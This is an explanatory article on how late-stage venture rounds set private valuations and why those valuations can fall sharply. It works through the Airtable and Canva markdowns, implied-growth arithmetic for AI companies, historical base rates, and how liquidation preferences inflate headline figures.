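# Why late-stage private valuations can fall sharply: venture pricing in the AI funding boom

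## How a late-stage funding round sets a valuation

Investors valued Airtable, which makes an online spreadsheet platform for businesses, at $11.7 billion in 2021. In August 2026, the Italian technology company Bending Spoons agreed to buy it for $1.285 billion. Airtable's recurring revenue had grown by more than 20% over the previous year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bending Spoons to acquire productivity software startup Airtable for $1.285B* (2026), so falling revenue does not explain the lower price.

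Many young technology companies spend more than they earn and cover the gap by selling shares in funding rounds. The early rounds, called seed, Series A and Series B, pay for a first product and its first customers. A late-stage round, usually Series C or later, is a sale of new shares by a private company that already has substantial revenue or scale. The company keeps the money from this sale, unlike in a secondary sale, where one holder sells existing shares to another and the company gets nothing.

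Venture capital funds do much of the buying, but hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporations now invest alongside them. NVCA (2026), the American trade association for venture investors, lists these among the "nontraditional investors" who supply a growing share of the money. Airtable had a similar mix. The Information reports that the hedge fund XN, Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital led its last rounds, three of which came in under two years. A lead investor typically negotiates the share price with the company, and the others in the round buy at that price. The headline valuation therefore starts as a deal between the company and one or two buyers. Investors who think the price is far too high stay out of the round, but this doesn't lower the price.

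### From one sale to a valuation

The post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. This is the company's value including the new cash. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation. The headline valuation in news reports is usually the post-money figure.

Suppose a company has 90 million shares. It creates 10 million more and sells them for $100 each, which brings in $1 billion.

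| | Before the new cash | After the new cash |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 90 million | 100 million |
| Price per share | $100 | $100 |
| Valuation | $9 billion (pre-money) | $10 billion (post-money) |
| A founder with 18 million shares owns | 20% | 18% |

The buyers paid $1 billion for 10% of the company, or $100 a share, which values the whole company at $10 billion. But nobody offered that price for the other 90 million shares, and nobody knows what they would have sold for if their owners had all tried to sell.

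In its last round, Airtable raised $735 million at a valuation of $11.7 billion, so the sale of about 6% of its shares set the value of the other 94%. Subtracting the new cash gives a pre-money valuation of just under $11 billion, which is probably why some accounts put the company's peak valuation at $11 billion and others at $11.7 billion.

The same multiplication applies when the price falls, so a small trade can remove the paper value that an earlier small trade largely created. If the next investor in the company in the table will pay only $40 a share, the value of the 100 million existing shares drops from $10 billion to $4 billion, even if that investor puts in no more than a couple of hundred million dollars.

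### Dilution and share classes

The founder in the table went from 20% to 18% without selling anything, through dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. At the round's price, the founder's stake was worth $1.8 billion both before the round (20% of $9 billion) and after it (18% of $10 billion), because the company now has an extra $1 billion in the bank. Dilution harms the founder when the company has to sell new shares at a low price, since it must then issue many more of them to raise the same sum.

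Dilution also means that the headline valuation can grow faster than a shareholder's investment. Suppose the same company later sells 25 million new shares at $120 each, raising $3 billion. It now has 125 million shares and a headline valuation of $15 billion, up 50%, but shares from the earlier round have gained only 20%. Of the $5 billion increase, $3 billion is the new investors' money. A company that often raises large amounts can report rising valuations while its share price climbs much more slowly.

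The headline valuation also applies the price of the newest preferred share to every share, including common shares. Preferred shares, which investors buy in a round, carry rights that common shares lack, such as a right to collect a set sum first when someone buys the company. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares. The Information reported that Airtable, for example, had around $900 million in cash that could go to preferred shareholders, with common shareholders taking what was left.

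### Marks and exits

An investor who paid $20 a share in an early round will normally raise the value of that stake in its accounts once a new buyer has paid $100 a share. This accounting value, called a mark, shows a fivefold gain, but the investor hasn't received any cash. It has to wait for an exit, when the company either lists on a stock market in an initial public offering (IPO) or is bought, though some holders can sell sooner through secondary sales at whatever price a buyer will pay.

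Private valuations far exceed the cash from exits. NVCA (2026) counted 859 American unicorns, which are private companies with a headline valuation of at least $1 billion, and put their combined valuation at $4.34 trillion. Exits across the whole American venture market in 2025 came to $217 billion, about 5% of that. This was a good year by recent standards, with twice the exit value of 2024. SpaceX, the rocket company, listed in the first half of 2026, yet a chart in the PitchBook-NVCA (2026) report for the second quarter still shows the value of private holdings above the total value of all exits since 2016.

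Many of those valuations are also old. The PitchBook-NVCA (2026) report for the end of 2025 bases its totals on each company's last known valuation, and 41% of unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022, so the totals include prices that investors paid years ago. Shares in companies that last raised in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount in secondary sales, according to figures from PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private deals, reported in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). At that discount, a holder who sells a stake marked at $100 million receives about $41 million.

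### What a falling valuation can mean

Accounts of the Airtable deal have often compared two different quantities when describing the fall in the company's valuation. Garfinkle (2026), in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, compares $1.28 billion with the $11.7 billion peak, a drop of 89%. But the lower number is an enterprise value, which excludes Airtable's large cash holdings, while the peak is a post-money valuation, which includes cash. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Airtable, put the value of all the company's shares, with cash included, at approximately $2.25 billion. Using that figure, the fall is about 81%. Gioino (2026), in *In its first deal since going public, Italian unicorn Bending Spoons buys*, wrote of a $9 billion discount, which fits this second comparison.

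The value of the business alone fell further than that. Airtable had raised about $1.4 billion in total, so it probably held between $735 million and $1.4 billion in cash after the 2021 round. If it had no debt, subtracting that cash from the $11.7 billion valuation means investors valued the business itself at between $10.3 billion and $11 billion. Bending Spoons is paying about 88% less for it. Shareholders lost slightly less than 88% because part of what they owned was cash, which kept its value.

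A fall like this can have three quite different causes, and reports of a "collapse in value" rarely separate them.

One reason a valuation can fall is that the business has become worth less. Customers may leave, a competitor may copy the product, or costs may turn out to be permanently higher than investors believed. The company will then produce less money over its life than investors expected, so its price should fall.

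A valuation can also fall when the business hasn't changed, because buyers will pay less for the same results. Investors often express the price of a young company as a revenue multiple, its value divided by its yearly revenue. A company with $100 million of revenue that sells at 30 times revenue is worth $3 billion. If its revenue grows to $150 million but the multiple drops to 10, the company is worth $1.5 billion, half its earlier value. Higher interest rates or a change in who is buying can lower the multiple.

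In other cases, the old valuation was the price per share that the keenest buyers paid for a small block of preferred shares, multiplied by a share count that included many shares with fewer rights. It never measured what the company was worth, so when it falls, the company may have lost nothing. The people who lose are those who treated the valuation as wealth, such as an employee who turned down a higher salary for common shares and valued them at the investors' price.

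Bending Spoons is buying Airtable for less than three times its annual recurring revenue, which had reached $480 million by the time of the sale in 2026. Airtable's earlier $11.7 billion valuation would be 24 times that revenue, and was presumably an even higher multiple of its 2021 revenue. Arithmetically, the lower multiple accounts for the entire fall in valuation.

Part of the drop in the multiple, though, is a judgement that the business has worse prospects than people once thought. A buyer who pays 24 times revenue is paying for future growth, and growth of 20% a year may be far less than the buyers of 2021 expected. Two prices five years apart can't show how much of the drop comes from worse prospects, how much from a weaker market, and how much from a 2021 valuation that was overstated from the start.

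Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst, told Garfinkle that "valuation compression remains the dominant theme" in many acquisitions. Besides Airtable, she cited Miro, which Bending Spoons also bought at a large discount in the same quarter.

### The size of the AI boom

The same arithmetic now applies to far larger sums, most of which go to artificial intelligence companies. By NVCA's count, AI companies received 50.9% of the money invested in American venture deals in 2024 and 65.4% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they received 86%, or $355.9 billion of $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). The total for those six months exceeded the $320 billion invested in all of 2025.

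The pace has eased since. The newsletter *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts AI at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in American deals through September. If that figure comes from the same data series as the half-year one, AI's share in the third quarter alone was a little under 70%. Worldwide, AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested in the third quarter, or 64%, according to figures from Crunchbase, another data firm, reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The global total was 25% lower than in the second quarter. AI's share was lower than in the previous two quarters but still 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

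A small number of very large rounds account for much of this funding. In the third quarter, a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in a single round, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. They took roughly a third of all the money. The largest rounds, at $5 billion each, went to the data software company Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence. Half of the quarter's capital went to companies founded since 2022. Dina reported that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half. Most venture funding now comes from a few hundred negotiations at most, and the prices agreed in them are used to value a great deal of other stock.

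Companies also now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time, but with 74% more capital, according to PitchBook data that Garfinkle cites. Garfinkle doesn't say what period the comparison starts from, so the percentages are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. An 80% cut would shorten a five-year climb to one year, leaving investors with a much shorter record to judge by when they set the price. The extra capital also matters because cash raised is added to the post-money valuation. A company that once needed $500 million to reach $5 billion would now need $870 million, and the money its investors had put in would equal 17% of the headline valuation instead of 10%.

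None of this shows that the prices are too high. A company that really grows five times as fast should reach $5 billion sooner, and PitchBook considers the shift towards AI structural rather than cyclical because AI coding tools make software cheaper to build and founders can start from existing models instead of training their own. Zheng, who is more doubtful, told Garfinkle that AI is expensive to run and that higher valuations "raise the bar to achieve profitable exits". An investor who buys in at a $5 billion valuation and wants to triple their money needs the share price to triple. If the company issues more shares before the exit, that requires a valuation above $15 billion.

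## The growth a price requires, and what a shortfall does to it

Investors who buy shares in a late-stage company are betting on how large it will be by the time they can sell. If they value a company with $200 million of yearly revenue at $10 billion, they are counting on growth. With a few assumptions, we can work backwards from the price to the implied path, which is the future revenue, margins and exit value the company needs for those investors to earn the return they require. They may never have written this path down, but they won't earn that return if the company falls well short of it.

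### From a price to a growth rate

The calculation fits on one line:

Required revenue at exit = V × (1 + r)^T ÷ (k × M)

Here V is today's post-money valuation, r is the required return (the yearly return investors demand for the risk), and T is the number of years until the exit. Today's shareholders keep a fraction k of their ownership after dilution, and buyers will pay a revenue multiple of M at the exit.

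Suppose a company with $200 million of yearly revenue has just raised money at a valuation of $10 billion. Its investors want a return of 25% a year and expect to exit in five years, after later rounds have diluted their ownership by a fifth, at a price that values the company at 8 times revenue. Money that earns 25% a year for five years grows 3.05-fold, so today's shareholders need their shares to be worth $30.5 billion at the exit. They will own only 80% of the company by then, so the whole company must be worth $38.1 billion. At 8 times revenue, that takes about $4.8 billion of revenue, 24 times what the company has now. Revenue has to grow 89% a year, reaching $377 million after one year, $711 million after two, and more than $2.5 billion after four.

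All of these inputs are guesses, and the required growth rate depends on them. If the exit values the company at 15 times revenue and investors accept a 15% annual return, the company needs only $1.7 billion of revenue, though that still means growing 53% a year for five years. If the exit takes seven years and the other inputs keep their original values, the required growth rate falls to 68% a year, but the revenue target rises to $7.5 billion because investors want their 25% return in the two extra years as well. The 89% figure is debatable, but it is hard to find plausible inputs under which a company priced at 50 times its revenue needs only ordinary growth.

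The multiple M stands in for everything that happens after the exit. Mauboussin and Callahan, investment researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley, argue in *Competitive Advantage Period* (2026) that multiples hide how much growth, return on investment and the cost of capital each contribute to a price. *The Math of Value and Growth* (2020), also by Mauboussin and Callahan, explains that a company creates value only when its investments earn more than the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Growth can therefore destroy value when those investments earn less, and two companies with identical revenue and growth can deserve very different multiples.

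Multiples follow growth only loosely, as figures from May 2026 show. The venture investor Tunguz, in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, put the AI laboratory Anthropic at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year, with expected growth of 165%. He put Cloudflare, a listed internet infrastructure company, at 23 times, with growth of only 29%. His reasons for Anthropic's lower multiple include its need for capital, doubts about its future profits, and its erratic growth. A buyer who picks an exit multiple of 8 is therefore also implicitly guessing about profits.

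### Repricing the company one year later

A year passes, and the company's revenue has grown 60%, to $320 million. Most companies never have such a year, but the implied path called for $377 million. Buyers now expect the company to keep growing at 60% for the four years that remain. To find out what they would pay, turn the formula round:

Price = expected revenue at exit × M × k ÷ (1 + r)^T

If revenue grows 60% a year for four more years, it will reach $2.1 billion, less than half the original target. At 8 times revenue, the company would be worth $16.8 billion at the exit. If dilution still takes a fifth, today's shareholders would own $13.4 billion of that. An investor who wants a return of 25% a year for four years can pay $5.5 billion for that stake today, which is 45% less than a year earlier, even though revenue grew 60% in that year.

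Buyers may also now assume a lower exit multiple and require a higher return. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| What buyers believe after one year | Price | Change from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The company is on its implied path | $12.5 billion | +25% |
| Revenue is $320 million, not $377 million, but will grow 89% a year from here | $10.6 billion | +6% |
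| Revenue will grow 60% a year from here | $5.5 billion | −45% |
| The exit will fetch 6 times revenue, not 8 | $4.1 billion | −59% |
| Investors want 30% a year, not 25% | $3.5 billion | −65% |

The missing revenue itself does little to lower the price. If buyers treated the weak year as bad luck and still expected 89% growth from then on, the price would rise slightly. Nearly all of the fall comes from buyers expecting slower growth over the next four years. Their expectation that 60% growth will continue is reasonable, because growth usually slows as companies get bigger.

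The price is a product of these quantities, so each change removes a percentage of what the previous changes left. Slower growth takes 56% off the $12.5 billion that shareholders were counting on by now, the lower multiple takes off a quarter of the remainder, and the higher required return takes off 15% of what is left after that. The total loss is 72%, less than the 96% you would get by adding the three percentages.

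The fall is so steep because growth compounds; multiplication alone doesn't explain it. One year of growth at 60% instead of 89% leaves the company with about 85% of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and five such years leave it with about 44%.

The three changes also tend to happen together. A buyer at the exit pays for growth after it, so a company that is already slowing will probably get a lower multiple. Investors who have just watched one fast-growing company disappoint may well demand a higher return from the next. A forecaster who treats the three changes as independent will underestimate how often they happen in the same year.

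The same calculation gives a higher price if the company grows faster than expected. If revenue rises to $440 million in the first year and buyers expect it to double in each of the next four, the original multiple and required return give a price of $18.5 billion, up 85%. An investor who paid $10 billion wasn't necessarily foolish, but the price is very sensitive to news about growth, in either direction.

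### Why interest rates matter so much

Investors compare the return they expect from a risky company with what they could earn safely, so when interest rates rise, they usually want a higher return from the company too. A higher required return makes a future payment worth less today, and the loss is larger the longer they have to wait for the money. If the required return goes from 25% to 30%, a payment due in one year loses about 4% of its value today, one due in five years loses 18%, and one due in ten years loses 32%.

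A young company that spends everything it earns on growth will have almost no cash for its owners in the near term. Mauboussin and Callahan note that even in ordinary valuations, the value assigned to the years beyond the detailed forecast is often the "vast majority of the worth". For a company that is losing money, that share can exceed 100 percent. An established business that pays dividends every year depends less on those distant years, since its owners get part of their money back sooner.

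Interest rates also affect the exit multiple, because buyers at the exit are paying for profits that come even later. Suppose the company, once mature, turns 24% of its revenue into cash for its owners, and this cash then grows by 5% a year forever. Buyers who want a return of 8% a year will pay 0.24 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or 8 times revenue. If they want 9%, they will pay 0.24 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or 6 times revenue, which is a quarter less.

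Together, the two effects cut the price by 36% with no change in the revenue forecast. Real multiples don't move this mechanically, because higher interest rates often come with faster inflation, which also raises revenue, and because buyers disagree about growth decades from now. But the calculation explains how investors can mark down a whole group of fast-growing companies at once in a year when every company met its sales targets. A one-point drop in the growth buyers expect after the exit, from 5% to 4%, would lower the multiple as much as the one-point rise in their required return.

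### Growing into a lower multiple

Companies facing a lower multiple often hope to grow into their old valuation. If the multiple halves, revenue must double to restore that valuation. In general, the number of years needed is ln(old multiple ÷ new multiple) ÷ ln(1 + annual revenue growth rate), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly revenue growth | Multiple falls from 20 to 10 | Multiple falls from 40 to 10 | Multiple falls from 50 to 8 |
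|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 10.1 years |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 60% | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 89% | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

The last column describes the company in the example, which investors bought at 50 times revenue and expect to sell at 8. Even if revenue grows 89% a year, it takes more than half of the five years to offset the lower multiple, and investors profit only from the growth after that. Airtable would need more than eleven years to be worth what investors paid for it in 2021, assuming it grows 20% a year and is valued at the multiple Bending Spoons is paying.

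These recovery times understate how long investors must wait, because they measure only the return to the old headline valuation. The share price takes longer to recover because of dilution, and investors wanted a profit, not just their money back. After a fall in the multiple, an investor who requires 25% a year from a company growing 20% will never catch up, because the value they need grows faster than the company.

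### How often companies grow this fast

Investors can judge an implied path by looking at the company's product, customers and competitors, or by checking how often companies of the same size have grown at the required rate. This frequency is called the base rate. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016), compiled at Credit Suisse, has the fullest set of these figures. It covers the world's 1,000 largest listed companies by market value from 1950 to 2015, including those that have since disappeared, and adjusts their growth for inflation.

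| Yearly sales at the start | Grew more than 45% a year for five years | Grew more than 45% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $325–700 million | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| $700 million–$1.25 billion | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $1.25–2 billion | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $2–3 billion | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The company in the example starts in the top row. Growth of 60% a year, at which its shareholders lost nearly half of their money, would still place it among the fastest-growing 7% of companies of its size. The original price of $10 billion required even faster growth, which very few companies have achieved. A buyer who had assumed growth of exactly 45% at the outset could have paid only $2.7 billion.

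The table has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. Each column counts only companies that survived the whole period, and about half of all listed companies disappear within ten years, so the true odds for a company at the start are somewhat worse. But many technology companies now grow fastest before they list, and the table leaves out those years. It therefore probably understates the odds for a private company with $200 million of revenue, and understates them less for one with $3 billion.

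Professional forecasters tend to ignore how widely outcomes vary. Mauboussin compared analysts' three-year sales forecasts for about 1,000 of the largest companies with past results. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 8.3 percentage points for the forecasts and 18.7 for the past results. Analysts predicted too few very poor or very strong results.

He also tested the hope Elon Musk expressed in early 2015 that Tesla, his electric car company, would grow 50% a year for a decade from sales of about $6 billion. No company of that size had managed even 45%. Tesla later became one of the two fastest American companies to go from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales, according to Epoch AI research reported by the technology news site The Decoder. That took seven years, a growth rate of about 39% a year, which was still slower than Musk had hoped.

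Base rates have sometimes been too pessimistic. In 2017, The Economist cited them to question a forecast that Amazon would grow 16% a year through 2025, since no company with over $100 billion of sales had kept up such a rate for so long. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledged in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (2021) that analysts' estimates by then implied growth of 27.6% a year from 2016 to 2022. Their explanation is that companies increasingly invest in things like software, which cost a lot to create but very little to copy. A successful software company can grow faster than a manufacturer because it doesn't need to build more factories to serve more customers.

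But software can also become obsolete very quickly, and then it has little resale value. BlackBerry, which once led the smartphone market, lost an average of 26.7% of its revenue a year for a decade. Among American companies from 1984 to 2020, the median technology company grew 7.9% a year over five years, against 5.0% for the median manufacturer, and growth rates varied more among the technology companies. Very fast growth and very fast decline are therefore both more believable for an AI company than the older tables suggest.

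### Whether AI companies have broken the base rates

OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and forecast $145 billion for 2029, which means growing 108% a year. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares this forecast with the record of every American listed company since 1950 that started with $2–5 billion of sales in today's money. Across nearly 18,900 five-year periods, the average growth rate was 7% a year, and no company grew as fast as OpenAI forecast. The same was true of Oracle's forecast that its cloud business would grow 75% a year, from $10 billion to $166 billion.

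OpenAI then raised its 2029 forecast to $184 billion, which implies growth of 118% a year. In a follow-up paper, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) named the internet provider AOL as the closest precedent. AOL grew 103% a year from 1997 to 2001, and did so by merging with Time Warner, a media company with more than five times its sales. Most of the 25 fastest-growing companies in the sample also grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions.

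Some readers objected that OpenAI should be compared with technology companies, not with every company since 1950. Narrowing the comparison doesn't help OpenAI, because a subset of the data can't contain a faster-growing company than the full set does. A better objection is that AI may be unlike anything in the data. Mauboussin and Callahan take this seriously, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that OpenAI's sales grew by about 255% in 2025. But they also note that the past 75 years include the integrated circuit and the commercial internet, which transformed the economy without producing a company that grew this fast.

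AI laboratories need enormous data centres, and large construction projects are usually late. In one database of 16,000 big projects, only 8.5% finished both on time and on budget. A laboratory with plenty of willing customers can still miss the growth its price requires because it lacks the data centres to run its models.

Events since then have favoured the optimists. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $40 billion by August 2026, and Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives these figures and concludes that both companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic's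 revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but their growth is exceptional under any accounting method.

AI companies have exceeded the base rates for growth over one or two years. AOL's five-year record of 103% a year still stands, though it looks beatable. To beat it from a 2024 starting point, OpenAI needs about $128 billion of sales in 2029. That would take growth of roughly 50% a year from $40 billion in August 2026. Reaching OpenAI's own forecast of $184 billion would take about 70% a year.

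Growth has begun to slow from a very fast pace. The two laboratories' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the underlying reports are too imprecise for these figures to be taken literally. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

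A company can grow at a record pace and still fall short of the growth its price implies. PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation "prices a specific path", when the company's annualised revenue was $47 billion. With the same inputs as in the example, the valuation requires about $460 billion of revenue in five years, or growth of 58% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) report that American companies starting with $25–50 billion of sales grew by an average of 3.6% a year over five years. A 25% annual return may be too much to expect from such a large company, but a 15% return would still require growth of 45% a year.

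Anthropic soon got ahead of the path, even though the price looks absurd by that standard. Once its annualised revenue reached $65 billion, it needed to grow only about 50% a year for the rest of the five years. Early growth matters a lot because every later year builds on it. The strong start makes the path more believable, but it is still risky because the price depends on Anthropic sustaining a growth rate for years that no company of its size has sustained before.

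### Canva's markdown in 2026

Canva, an Australian company that makes online design software, shows the effect of a milder disappointment. In August 2026 it cut its expected growth rate by a third, to 20%, according to *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026). Its second-quarter revenue had risen 25.2% from a year earlier, to $921.9 million, but missed its internal guidance. The venture firms Blackbird and Airtree, two of its longest-standing investors, lowered their valuation of the company by 17%, from $42 billion to $34.9 billion. Canva's internal valuation, which sets the price at which employees can sell shares, fell 20% over the past year, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion.

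According to internal figures, Canva's annualised revenue rose from about $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $3.7 billion a year later. Its valuation multiple fell 36%, from roughly 13 times revenue to a little over 8, and the 25% rise in revenue offset less than half of that drop. The multiples are approximate because the valuation dates may not line up exactly with the quarters, but the decline is clear.

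The faster a company's price assumes it will grow, the more revenue it loses when growth falls short by a given fraction. In the example, growth is cut by about a third, from 89% to 60%, and revenue after five years is 56% lower than the price assumed. A cut of a third from 30% to 20% would leave revenue about 8% lower after one year and a third lower after five.

If nothing else had changed, five years of growth at 20% instead of 30% would have cut the $42 billion valuation to about $28 billion. The investors' new mark is $34.9 billion, which corresponds to a little over two years of slower growth. Either they expect growth to recover, or they have not yet fully accounted for the bad news. We can't tell which from the marks because, as Dina stresses, nobody bought or sold the company at these prices.

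Canva's explanation supports the hopeful reading. Its chief executive, Melanie Perkins, said that demand for its new AI features far exceeded expectations, and that the company slowed their release because each AI task cost too much to run. She says the cost per task has since fallen by nearly 90%. If this fully explains the shortfall, Canva has postponed some growth rather than lost it, and a modest markdown makes sense. But a delay still lowers the valuation. Shilovsky (2026), in *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot*, reported that the company might postpone its stock market listing again, which would make T larger in the formula. For investors who want 25% a year from a company growing 20% a year, each extra year lowers the price they can pay today by 4%.

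The gloomier reading is that AI has damaged the business itself. Customers can now make images with other companies' AI tools, which lowers Canva's expected growth. They also expect Canva to offer AI features that cost it money with each use, which lowers the profit on each dollar of revenue and so the multiple. *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported that in early November Canva laid off or asked to relocate 22% of its staff, about 1,200 people. Perkins told them that "small changes won't be enough". The cuts and her statement, which came nearly three months after the August marks, are hard to reconcile with a brief delay.

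### A price is an average over outcomes

The method's main limitation is that the implied path describes only one possible future. Investors can pay $10 billion for a company with $200 million of revenue without expecting revenue to reach $4.8 billion, as long as they believe the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes is high enough.

Suppose the company in the example has a 5% chance of being worth $600 billion at the exit, a 20% chance of $30 billion and a 75% chance of $3 billion. The average is $38.3 billion, just above the $38.1 billion that the price requires. The price is therefore fair by the investors' own standard, even though the company has a 95% chance of falling short of its implied path and, in the most likely case, its investors lose about three-quarters of their money. A low base rate of success wouldn't prove the price wrong, because even if the rate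 is one in twenty or one in a hundred, the rare success can be large enough to make up for the other losses.

The chance may not need to be as high as 5%. Part of the 25% annual return that investors require compensates for failures that a single path leaves out. An investor who has already counted those failures can reasonably ask for less. At 15% a year, a chance of just under 3% of the $600 billion outcome would support the same $10 billion price. This is the soundest defence of high AI valuations, and some economists have built theories of booms around it.

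It also means that a price can fall by nearly half on news that barely changes the company's likely future. If a rival's progress cuts the chance of the $600 billion outcome from 5% to 2%, and the worst case becomes three percentage points more likely, the average drops to $20.3 billion and the price falls by 47%. The company's revenue this year and its most likely outcome would be the same, so an outsider who looked only at its accounts would see no reason for the fall.

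Mauboussin's *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (2023), which Morgan Stanley summarises on its website, found that 2% of American listed companies created 90% of the total wealth over about half a century, while nearly 60% created no value. Investors can still pay too much for a chance of owning one of the 2%. *Opportunities and Expectations*, a June 2026 report in the same series, found that shares whose prices depended least on investments the company had yet to make outperformed those whose prices depended most on them. Buyers of listed shares therefore seem to have overpaid for distant growth on average, though a group of shares that does poorly on average can easily include a company as successful as Amazon.

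## How investor protections lift the headline above the company's value

In the last example, the most likely outcome was a $3 billion exit that cost investors most of their money. In practice they might lose nothing, because their preferred shares can entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. That right makes a new preferred share worth more than a common share, although the headline valuation counts both at the same price.

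### What each protection pays

Investors call this right to be paid first a liquidation preference. It applies when someone buys the company or it closes down, and a 1x preference pays back what the investor put in. The investor can usually give up the preference and convert to common shares for a percentage of the proceeds, which pays more if the company sells for a high price.

Suppose new investors put $1 billion into a company for 10% of its shares, at a headline valuation of $10 billion. They get a senior 1x preference, which entitles them to get their $1 billion back before any other shareholder is paid. If a buyer later pays $2 billion for the company, the new investors take back their full $1 billion, because a 10% share of the sale would be only $200 million. The other shareholders, who own 90% of the company, divide the remaining $1 billion. They get about $11 million for each 1%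 of the company, which is 89% less than the $100 million it was worth at the headline valuation.

| Sale price | New investors receive | Others receive for each 1% | Others would receive without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $150 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $44 million | $50 million |
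| $2 billion | $1 billion | $11 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $10 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing | $5 million |

Founders and employees may do even worse, because earlier investors usually hold preferences too. If those investors had put in $600 million for 20% of the company, they would collect that $600 million next from the $2 billion sale. That would leave $400 million for the holders of the other 70%, or less than $6 million for each 1%.

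Seniority matters most when a sale doesn't raise enough to cover all the preferences. In a $1 billion sale, the new investors would take everything if they ranked first. If they ranked equally with the earlier investors, the two groups would split the money in proportion to their claims, and the new investors would get $625 million.

Some investors negotiate stronger protections. A 2x preference would give the new investors the whole $2 billion in the example. Participation lets investors collect their preference and then take their percentage of what remains, often up to a cap. If the company sold for $5 billion and nobody else claimed a preference, participating investors would receive $1 billion plus 10% of the other $4 billion, or $1.4 billion. Accruing dividends increase the preference each year.

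These protections help little in an IPO, because preferred shares usually have to convert to common shares, so some investors ask for separate protection. An IPO ratchet gives them extra shares if the listing price is below an agreed level. Suppose investors paid $1 billion for a 10% stake and the company lists at a value of $5 billion. Their stake is then worth only $500 million. A ratchet that guarantees their money back would raise it to 20%, diluting the other shareholders.

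Other contracts let preferred shareholders refuse to convert to common stock if the listing price, or the amount the listing raises, is too low. This can amount to a veto, since a company may struggle to list while some investors keep their preferred shares. Those investors can then hold out for a sale, in which their liquidation preference applies.

### Why a protected share raises the headline

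Investors will pay more for a share that comes with protection. Suppose the company in the example has an even chance of selling for $15 billion or $500 million, and that the time until the sale doesn't matter. The new investors would convert and receive $1.5 billion at the higher price, or take the whole $500 million at the lower one. Their average payout is $1 billion, which is what they paid, so the deal is fair.

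But the company is worth only $7.75 billion on average, and the $10 billion headline is 29% above that. The gap comes from the preference, and nobody has misjudged the company's prospects. Without the preference, the investors' 10% would have been worth $775 million, so they paid another $225 million for it. The headline calculation applies that extra payment to all the shares, but the other shares are worth less because the preference takes money from them. Each 1% that the others hold is worth $75 million on average.

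### The study of 135 unicorns

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect at 135 American unicorns whose latest funding rounds took place before February 2017. The companies had an average of eight share classes. The researchers, helped by three lawyers and three law students, extracted the terms from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out the rights of each class.

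Their model replaces the two sale prices in the example with a full range of possible exits. It assumes that the company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, and that an exit comes after four years on average. The more valuable the company is by then, the more likely it is to list instead of being bought. For each possible exit, the model calculates which investors would convert and what each class would receive. It then solves for the company value today that makes this equation true:

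I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X)]

Here, I is the amount the newest investors paid, T is the time until the exit, X is the company's value then, and f(X) is what those investors would receive. E is the average over all possible exits, and r is the risk-free interest rate. This method, which traders also use to price options, accounts for risk by adjusting the probabilities rather than the interest rate. It suits preferred shares because a liquidation preference works like an option to sell the shares back at their original price.

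Gornall and Strebulaev first applied the model to a typical company raising $100 million at a $1 billion headline valuation. Each row of the table after the first changes one of the standard terms.

| Newest investors' terms | Headline exceeds model value by |
|---|---|
| Standard: 1x preference, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% |
| Senior to all other shareholders | 36% |
| 1.25x preference | 42% |
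| Participation without a cap | 53% |
| No forced conversion in any listing below the round's price | 55% |
| Money back guaranteed in a listing | 56% |
| 25% gain guaranteed in a listing | 75% |
| 2x preference | 94% |

Seven percentage points of the standard 30% gap come from stock options set aside for future employees rather than from investor protections. The headline valuation includes these options even though nobody owns them yet. The gap also shrinks as the round grows, from 44% for a $10 million investment to 14% for a $400 million investment at the same headline valuation.

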